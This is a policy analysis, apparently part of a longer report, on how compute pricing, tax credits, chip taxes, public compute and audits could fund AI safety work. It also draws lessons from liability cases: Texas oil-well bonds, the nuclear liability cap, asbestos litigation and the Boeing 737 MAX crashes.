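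Helping the more careful developer can also backfire. Suppose one developer correctly judges how hard safety is, and its rival underestimates it. If the rival is wildly overconfident and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, it is better to help the careful developer. But helping the rival may be safer if it is only somewhat overconfident.

A less careful developer that falls behind will give up a lot of safety to catch up, while a careful one won't. A discount on computing power for the careful developer therefore pushes its rival to give up safety, while a discount for the rival removes some of that pressure.

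Jensen and colleagues checked these claims numerically but did not prove them. Their program adjusted each developer's choices in response to the other's until neither wanted to change. They accepted a claim if it held for every combination of values they tried, so it may fail for others.

In the research summary *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising. A discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better and could be much cheaper. In the running example, a developer spends $10 billion a year on compute. Cutting its whole bill by 40% to make the filter affordable costs $4 billion, while paying 40% of the filter's cost takes only $4 million and doesn't make performance any cheaper.

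### Whose compute should safety use?

A developer that wants more compute for safety can't always buy it. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic has told investors that demand for compute has historically exceeded what is available. When there is none to buy, extra compute for safety has to come from serving customers or from research on stronger models, and the developer gives up the work that compute would have done there.

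Gan models a single lab over the same 18 months of very rapid progress as in the racing model, and again starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe. At full speed, the lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. A regulator can move compute into safety, but customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months.

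Taking compute from customers doesn't change the pace of research. Taking it from capability research slows the lab down, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. Halving capability research's share makes the lab finish about four months late if its total computing power is growing, and seven and a half months late if it stays the same.

The better source of compute depends mainly on whether customers can use what capability research no longer needs once the lab finishes. If they can, they gain a lot from an early finish, so it is better to take compute from them now than to delay the lab. If they can't, a delay hurts them less, and some compute should come from capability research too. In the baseline, the dividing line is at 63.5% of the lab's compute being usable by customers after it finishes.

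The table shows some of the best plans Gan found within the 11.5% limit.

| Plan | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Fixed shares, taken from customers | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Fixed shares, taken from research | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |
| Two stages, taken from customers | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
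| Twelve stages, taken from customers | 50% | Over a third at first, later 5% | The rest | 51.0% |

The third plan applies if customers can never use more than 45% of the compute. Otherwise, delaying the finish would cost them more than the limit allows.

At this limit, the timing of safety research matters more than who gives up the compute. Early safety research protects against all the later danger. Customers also lose less from it, because the lab has less compute at the start and its models are less useful. With twelve stages, letting the lab cut capability research as well lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point.

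These figures describe a scenario and aren't forecasts. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead of 75%, the best plan that takes compute from customers lowers it to about 14%, and the dividing line stays at 63.5%. But the line depends heavily on how quickly customers' benefits from extra compute diminish. It ranges from about 37% to 240% in Gan's tests, and when the line is above 100%, capability research should always give up compute.

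The answer also changes if capability research already uses more than about 64% of the lab's compute, because losing a little compute then delays that research less. Anthropic's accounts suggest it may be above that level. At most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, which left at least 73% for everything else. Gan concludes that any extra compute for safety at Anthropic should come from capability research. But the 73% also includes serving free users, the company's own use of its models and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

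The model represents competition only as a limit on how far the lab may fall behind, not as rivals that respond to the lab's choices. It therefore leaves out the reward for finishing first, which is central to Gan's racing model.

### Credits for safety spending

Governments already subsidize compute, but apparently none requires safety in return. Shenzhen, China, for example, has a program worth 500 million yuan a year that covers up to half of compute costs, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026). In that paper's model, when compute is expensive, such a subsidy can cost more than customers gain from it, even before counting harm from accidents.

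The closest proposal in the United States is a tax credit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) suggests giving companies back 25% of what they spend on AI security research and responsible development. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reports that, to qualify, a company must spend more on such research than it did the year before and publish its findings.

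If the safeguard in the running example qualified, the credit would lower its cost from $10 million to $7.5 million a year, and the λ needed to break even would fall from 50% to 37.5%. A developer with a λ of 30% saves only $6 million from the safeguard, so it would still lose $1.5 million a year and would need a 40% credit to break even. The condition on rising spending is also a problem, because a safeguard that costs $10 million every year increases spending only in the first year.

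A credit based on spending also weakens the incentive to make safeguards cheaper. Suppose a redesign cuts the filter's cost from $10 million to $420,000, the cost at Anthropic's newer overhead. The developer would save $9.58 million without the credit, but only about $7.2 million with a 25% credit on its spending. The redesign is still worthwhile, but a more expensive one might not be.

Jensen's discount for passing an audit avoids this problem, because a developer gets the same reward no matter how little it spends to pass. The government should probably pay a fixed amount instead of a percentage of the compute bill. A percentage makes every extra chip cheaper, which encourages more spending on performance, and that can backfire in the race.

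The Tax Foundation, a US research group, describes a 2026 congressional proposal that would stop companies from immediately deducting the full cost of an AI data center. Data centers with one of the two highest ratings under LEED, a green building certificate, would keep the deduction. Congress could make the deduction depend on a safety certificate in the same way. But inspectors can certify a building's design once, whereas the models running inside it may change every few months and belong to several companies.

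### Taxing chips to pay for safety research

A tax on compute could both slow the race and raise money for safety research. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ends a paper on AI risk by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on such research.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that people would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death, more than a year's economic output per person. If the danger from AI falls within the next 20 years, that valuation could justify spending 5% of a country's output every year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones tried, spending at least 1% a year was worthwhile, even without counting future generations. For the United States, 1% is roughly $300 billion.

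A chip tax doesn't have to raise that much to be useful. A 10% tax on one developer's $10 billion compute bill would raise $1 billion a year if the developer didn't reduce its use of compute. That would pay for 33 projects like the $30 million one that each of five developers might leave to its rivals. Public money could make safety work more productive for every developer, which would mean a higher A in Jensen and colleagues' formula.

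However, the tax would also apply to safeguards. The filter in the running example would cost $11 million a year instead of $10 million, and the λ needed to break even would rise to 55%. Exempting the filter would cost the government only $1 million, but officials would have to check which compute the filter used. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* considers lower taxes for systems that score well on safety tests, but warns that companies might learn to pass the tests without making their systems much safer.

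Congress would also have to decide exactly what to tax, and each choice leaves a gap:

- A tax on tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, reaches the models' users but misses much of the training. It could even encourage a lab to move compute from customers to capability research.
- A tax on rented compute reaches training as well, but large companies can avoid it by building their own data centers.
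- A tax on data centers' electricity reaches both, but it also falls on computing that has nothing to do with AI, and companies can move their data centers abroad.

Critics think any such tax is a mistake. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* quotes a Brookings study that compares it to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, distinguishes a tax on the stock of chips and data centers from a tax on their use, and advises anyone who wants more output to avoid both.

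Compute taxes make useful work more expensive, which is a strong objection to using them for general revenue. The objection is weaker if computing harms outsiders in ways its price doesn't reflect. Even then, the tax is a crude way to reduce accidents, because it is the same for a chip that runs a weather forecast as for one that trains a dangerous model. A low rate that mainly funds research would do less damage than one high enough to slow the AI race.

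The current US tax proposals have other purposes. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill from Representative Greg Casar that would tax AI companies on tokens or revenue, at a rate tied to unemployment. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that the money would go into a trust fund for job programs in areas such as childcare, housing and scientific research. Virginia has approved a tax on data centers' electricity use, apparently the first of its kind in the country, in response to concerns about the data centers' social effects.

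For the 2026 budget year, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests advanced models. A 0.1% tax on that developer's $10 billion compute bill would raise the same amount. But the law would have to reserve the money for safety, or a later Congress could spend it on something else.

### Public compute

Governments can also buy compute and let outside researchers use it. This could improve safety methods without giving any racing developer a discount. A submission to Britain's *Future of compute review* recommended more compute for universities, especially for researchers working on AI safety, security and beneficial uses.

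A bill in the US Congress, H.R. 8516, would set up a national AI research resource with compute, data and places to test systems. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, the resource could charge fees but would have to offer some free access. The bill would support AI research in general, so safety researchers would have to compete with other AI researchers for compute unless Congress reserved a share for them.

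Compute alone also can't give outsiders access to a company's strongest models. University researchers could develop a new filter on an open model, but to test it on a leading model, they would need help from that model's developer.

### Checking how developers use compute

Credits, tax exemptions and minimum shares of compute for safety all require somebody to check what the compute was used for. A cloud company can often tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Distinguishing safety research from capability research is much harder, because the same experiment can serve both. For example, OpenAI's training of InstructGPT improved the model's behavior and also made it much more useful.

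A 25% credit for safety research would give developers an incentive to label ordinary research as safety research. A developer that relabeled $1 billion of ordinary research would receive $250 million for work it was already doing.

Developers' own records may not yet be good enough for an audit. According to Gan, Anthropic manages its compute as one pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, but based this on staff's best-effort labels for a single week in 2026. The White House accord requires audits of safety controls but doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research.

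Voluntary promises are also easy to abandon. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to making future superintelligent systems safe. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that less than a year later the company had disbanded the team responsible for this work, and both of the team's leaders had resigned.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring developers to use a minimum share of their compute, for example 25%, for safety research and to publish the results and nearly all the code. A developer that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its rivals. Auditors would therefore mainly check that developers published everything required, which is easier than judging whether each experiment counts as safety research.

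Another rule would reserve a minimum share of compute for outside customers. If that share were 70%, only 5% would be left for capability research, compared with 50% in Gan's full-speed scenario. All the extra safety compute would therefore come from capability research, and customers would get more than before. Auditors would have to watch for fake customers, such as a company that buys the model's answers and sends them back to the lab as training data.

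The auditors would need access similar to an employee's, which METR already has at Anthropic. AI Futures Project recommends a trial with a minimum safety share of 5–20%. The share would start low enough that little would go wrong if developers used all of it for capability research. The trial would also test how much publication harms the research. A developer that must publish its code may keep its newest models and methods out of the experiments, so the published work might not cover the systems that most need safeguards.

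## Industries where the harm stayed with others

An audit of how a developer uses its compute can happen before anything goes wrong, whereas liability takes effect afterwards, and only if the company responsible still exists and has to pay. Companies in several older industries paid for little of the harm they caused. Boeing did pay for the crashes of its 737 MAX, but the prospect of paying hadn't led it to prevent them.

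### Moving dangerous work to small companies

In the early 1970s, changes in US liability rules made hazardous work more expensive for companies with money to lose. A large company could make the work safer, or it could stop doing the work and buy the product from a small company that might no longer exist when its workers fell ill decades later.

*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) studied how many small companies entered US industries between 1967 and 1980, and found that greater liability tended to bring more of them into risky sectors. Their related book chapter suggests that large companies' efforts to shed dangerous work may be a significant problem.

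An AI developer could do something similar. Suppose a developer could pay for the whole $2 billion accident in the running example, but moves the product into a subsidiary that has $50 million. If courts treat the two companies as separate, λ falls from 100% to 2.5%, and the $10 million safeguard saves only $500,000 a year. A small company can't afford to train the strongest models, but it can run one or build a risky product on it.

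However, liability can reduce harm even when some companies escape it. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares accidental pollution in US states with different liability rules, and allows for the possibility that pollution led states to adopt strict liability. It finds that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe. Small firms may have specialized in riskier production, but their number did not necessarily grow.

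### Oil and gas wells in Texas

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it, which means sealing the hole at several depths so that nothing leaks into groundwater or the air. If the owner has gone bankrupt or disappeared, the well becomes an "orphan", and usually nobody plugs it unless the government pays. A small company can therefore collect the income from a well and leave taxpayers to pay for the cleanup.

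In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond, a financial guarantee that the state can use if the producer doesn't clean up. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers priced these bonds based on a producer's safety record and ability to cover environmental costs. A producer with little money and a bad record would have to pay more or leave the industry.

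Texas phased the rule in, which allowed Boomhower (2019) to measure its effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*. Each company had to comply when it renewed its yearly license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so companies couldn't choose a later one to avoid the rule. Boomhower could compare the output of companies that already had bonds with that of companies still waiting to renew.

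The smallest producers were the most likely to leave. The table's estimates come from the study's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, and each year runs from March to February.

| Producers, by size | Left in the year before the rule | Left in the year it took effect | Left in the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
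| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Producers in the smallest fifth had less than about $27,000 in annual revenue, so plugging even one well could cost them most of it. The smallest four-fifths of companies also cut their output by about 5% when they became bonded. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some expensive production stopped, and Boomhower thinks it may have cost society more than it was worth.

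The rule had large environmental benefits. Companies that left the industry after the change orphaned 65% fewer wells per lease they had operated, and the smallest 80% of them orphaned 76% fewer. Departing companies left about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule and about three afterwards. Violations of water protection rules fell by 24%. Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas out of control, fell by 69% per active drilling rig.

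These environmental figures compare Texas before and after the law, so something else could have caused part of the change. Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana, which didn't make a similar rule change. In that comparison, the effect on orphan wells was almost the same, but the estimated drop in blowouts was smaller, at 51%. Texas's other new oil and gas rules in those years were mostly procedural.

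The rule also seems to have prevented harm worth much more than the cleanup costs. Boomhower estimates that each orphan well causes about $111,000 of damage through contaminated groundwater and methane, while the state spends about $14,300 to plug one. Nearly all the damage estimate comes from what Texans said they would pay to protect groundwater and from rough guesses about how often wells leak, so the true figure could be very different. But plugging could cost much more and still cost society less than the damage.

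The bonds worked even though they were small. In testimony on a later bill, the Sierra Club, an environmental group, said that the required bond was $2 for each foot of depth, or $2,000 for a 1,000-foot well, while plugging a well cost $23,000 on average. A producer with more than 100 wells could cover them all with a $250,000 bond. With bonds this small, a producer could still save a lot of money by leaving its wells unplugged. The rule probably worked largely because the companies with the worst records couldn't get affordable bonds.

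### Why the Texas repair was incomplete

Texas still has thousands of orphan wells. The Texas Tribune (2025) counted nearly 8,900 in May, and Mother Jones (2025) reported more than 10,000 by December. IEEFA, an energy research group, cites a state estimate that plugging the wells already approved for public cleanup will cost $202 million, a record for the program. ProPublica put the cost of plugging and cleaning up all the state's wells at $37.9 billion. The bonds total $565 million, less than 2% of that amount, though many owners will plug their own wells.

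Selling old wells makes it easier to avoid the cost of plugging them. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed wells in Texas and three other states. According to the NBER's summary of the study, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), 8% of wells changed operators in a typical year, and the less valuable ones tended to go to smaller companies. Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similar wells that had not changed hands.

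Small companies may buy old wells because they can run them more cheaply. They also have less to lose by going bankrupt, which alone can make a well worth more to them. Armitage told Resources for the Future that regulators worry about pressing a company so hard that it abandons its wells. She recommends requiring an adequate bond from the start of a well's life, before its income declines. Texas instead passed a law in 2025 aimed at wells idle for 15 years, and enforcement doesn't begin until September 2027.

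The Texas bond resembles the proposed insurance mandates for AI developers, and its results support the idea that such a mandate can remove some of the least careful companies. The comparison fits small AI companies, such as Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, better than the largest developers. The bigger difference is that every well eventually needs plugging and engineers know roughly what that costs, while a company that guarantees payment for an AI accident has to guess whether one will ever happen. The guarantor may also have no safer AI developer to compare with, whereas Texas already had larger producers with better records.

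### The cap on nuclear liability

In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited US nuclear plants' liability to the public. Heyes, an economist writing for the Cato Institute (2002), explains that lawmakers expected to need it for only ten years, while the industry was young. Congress has since extended it repeatedly, most recently to the end of 2065.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of coverage for all current commercial reactors. The plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million. If damages exceed that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $165.9 million with a possible surcharge. Together, the layers provide about $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether to pay for anything beyond that.

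The table shows what this means for an accident at one reactor. The last column is the share borne by each reactor in the pool, including the one that had the accident.

| Harm to the public | Share paid by the industry and its insurers | Share charged to each reactor |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 100% | 1% |
| $90 billion | 18% | 0.18% |
| $500 billion | 3.3% | 0.03% |

The accident in the middle row is about the size of the Fukushima disaster in Japan, where the public's losses exceeded $90 billion. That disaster involved three reactors, and the Congressional Research Service calculates that the US liability limit for a similar one would be $47.8 billion. An operator would also lose a valuable plant and pay to clean up its own site, so it has more reason to prevent an accident than the table shows, but no more reason to prevent a $500 billion accident than a $90 billion one.

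Smaller reactors can have even less insurance. One planned plant design, with six 77-megawatt reactors, would need at most $74 million of cover, because each reactor is below the 100-megawatt threshold for joining the pool. The federal government would pay for further damage, up to a total of $560 million. AI laws that apply only to models above a certain size could create a similar gap.

Nobody has a good estimate of how much the cap is worth to the industry. One study put it at up to $33 million per reactor per year, in 2001 dollars. Heyes and a colleague corrected an error in that study and got a figure about ten times lower. Both papers worked backwards from the premiums plants already paid, which assumes insurers know the true risk. Heyes now considers both estimates unreliable because nobody knows that risk.

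The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* instead used engineering studies of accidents and estimated about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. Its explanation doesn't support that figure, though, because the $500 billion accident it describes, happening three times in 100 million years, comes to only $15,000 a year. The larger figure must include other accidents or use a higher probability. The estimate is also too low if the engineering studies understate the probability of accidents.

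Supporters of the act point out that it pays victims quickly. After a severe release, operators must give up most of their legal defenses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area during the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. A larger accident might take longer to settle, because each reactor's owner pays at most $24.7 million a year into the second layer, which would take almost seven years to fill at that rate.

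Defenders of the system also argue that operators have a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant. The operators' joint property insurer requires membership. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that this peer pressure made plants safer because operators knew that one company's accident could turn the public against them all.

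The shared liability is probably a smaller part of that motive. Suppose each reactor has a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an accident that uses up the whole pool. The owner of one reactor would expect to pay only about $156,000 a year for accidents at the other 94. It would lose far more if a disaster at another owner's plant forced its own to close.

AI developers have no legal cap like this one, but their assets and insurance similarly limit what they can pay. They might also fear that one company's accident would bring strict rules for everyone. However, AI developers compete directly, while many US utilities had regional monopolies when they began inspecting one another and could share safety lessons without helping a rival take their customers. Nuclear plants also need a federal license to operate, while the White House accord on AI has no penalties. Even licensing leaves room for choice.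 In a Canadian court case over a similar cap, the economist Ralph Winter testified that an internal memo showed the utility Ontario Hydro still had discretion over safety and looked for cheaper alternatives.

### Asbestos and the cost of waiting

Asbestos is a fireproof mineral that companies used in insulation, and its fibers can cause lung disease and cancer. Mesothelioma, one of these cancers, usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. Courts eventually made asbestos makers pay enormous sums, but most of the payments came decades after workers had breathed in the dust.

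Some asbestos companies knew about the danger early. In 1935 the president of one manufacturer wrote to a lawyer at another, Johns-Manville, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." Workers' compensation laws generally prevented employees from suing their own employers, and for decades few tried to sue the companies that made the asbestos insulation.

Clarence Borel began installing insulation in Texas and Louisiana in 1936. Doctors diagnosed him with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 1969, and he sued the insulation's manufacturers that year. He died of mesothelioma before the trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld an award of about $79,000 and ruled that manufacturers were strictly liable for failing to warn workers. The ruling, 37 years after Borel started the job, opened the way for many more claims.

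Delay reduces a company's reason to be careful even if every victim eventually wins. If a company discounts future costs at a yearly rate r and pays T years after the harm, a safeguard with no other costs or benefits pays for itself only when

**c < λ(p₀ − p₁)H / (1 + r)^T**

At a discount rate of 5%, $1 due in 37 years is worth about 16 cents today. The safeguard in the running example would then save a developer with a λ of 100% only $3.3 million a year, instead of $20 million. The $10 million safeguard would lose money if the delay were longer than about 14 years. The managers who decide against it may also have retired by the time anybody sues.

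Asbestos claims eventually came to much more than many companies could pay. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 with about 16,500 claims against it. The trust that took over those claims ran short of money soon after it began paying, and in recent years it has paid only about 5% of the value it assigns to a claim. *Asbestos Litigation* (RAND, 2005) estimated that about 730,000 people had filed claims by the end of 2002, at a total cost of $70 billion. Only about 42% of that money reached the claimants after legal costs. Companies can therefore pay heavily for harm while the victims still receive little.

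Regulation was slow too. The United States did not ban the last kind of asbestos still in commercial use until 2024.

Some possible harms from AI could take years to notice, such as emotional dependence on chatbots or the loss of skills that people stop practicing. By then the developer may have replaced the model many times. Tracing the cause could be even harder than for asbestos, because doctors can link mesothelioma to asbestos with unusual confidence, whereas depression has many causes. But AI companies often keep chat logs, which can show exactly what a model told a user. The asbestos comparison also doesn't fit a sudden cyberattack or power failure well, since the harm would be obvious within hours, though its source might not be.

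### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing had the money to pay for its accidents, and investigators could trace them to its product. Two new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led a flight control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The system relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had not described it in the pilots' manual.

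The US House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, traces many of the decisions to competition with Airbus. In 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, was preparing to order many fuel-efficient Airbus A320neos. Boeing quickly decided to put new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added MCAS.

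Boeing also promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training for the new version. Its 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines included a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if they did. Southwest initially ordered 150, so simulator training could have cost Boeing $150 million on that contract alone. The committee found that this gave Boeing a strong reason to play down MCAS, because regulators might have required training for an important new system.

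The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), relied on some Boeing employees to check the company's work on its behalf. The committee found that some of them knew about problems and did not report them to the FAA. These employees had a conflict of interest much like that of the private building inspectors criticized after the Grenfell Tower fire.

In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the 737 MAX crisis would cost it $18.6 billion in compensation to airlines and higher production costs. A year later it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had defrauded the FAA. The largest part of that went to airlines, $500 million went to the victims' families, and $243.6 million was a fine. At $10 million a life, the 346 deaths were a loss of about $3.5 billion. Airlines and passengers also lost a great deal, so these figures don't give an exact λ, but it was clearly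 high.

Suppose simulator training would have prevented the crashes. If Boeing had considered only the Southwest discount, paying $150 million to avoid an $18.6 billion loss would have been worthwhile whenever the chance of that loss exceeded 0.8%. If the training had cost $1 million for each of the roughly 5,000 aircraft customers had ordered by early 2019, the chance would have had to exceed about 27%. Boeing's decision therefore depended heavily on how likely it thought a disaster was.

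Boeing had reason to doubt its assumption that pilots would recognize and correct an MCAS failure within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came about four months after the first.

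Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more control over the company employees who check aircraft on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems. Even after these changes, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight in January 2024 because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place.

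An AI developer can face similar pressure when a rival is about to release a better model and customers want an upgrade that works without retraining their staff. The developer may also rely on untested assumptions about how quickly a person will notice and correct a system's mistake. A higher λ won't change its decision much if its managers believe an accident is almost impossible. Requiring a test by people who don't report to those managers could do more.

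The comparison with AI is weaker after an accident. Crash investigators recovered flight recorders and identified the faulty system within weeks, and governments worldwide grounded the fleet. An AI accident may leave no comparable record, and nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded.
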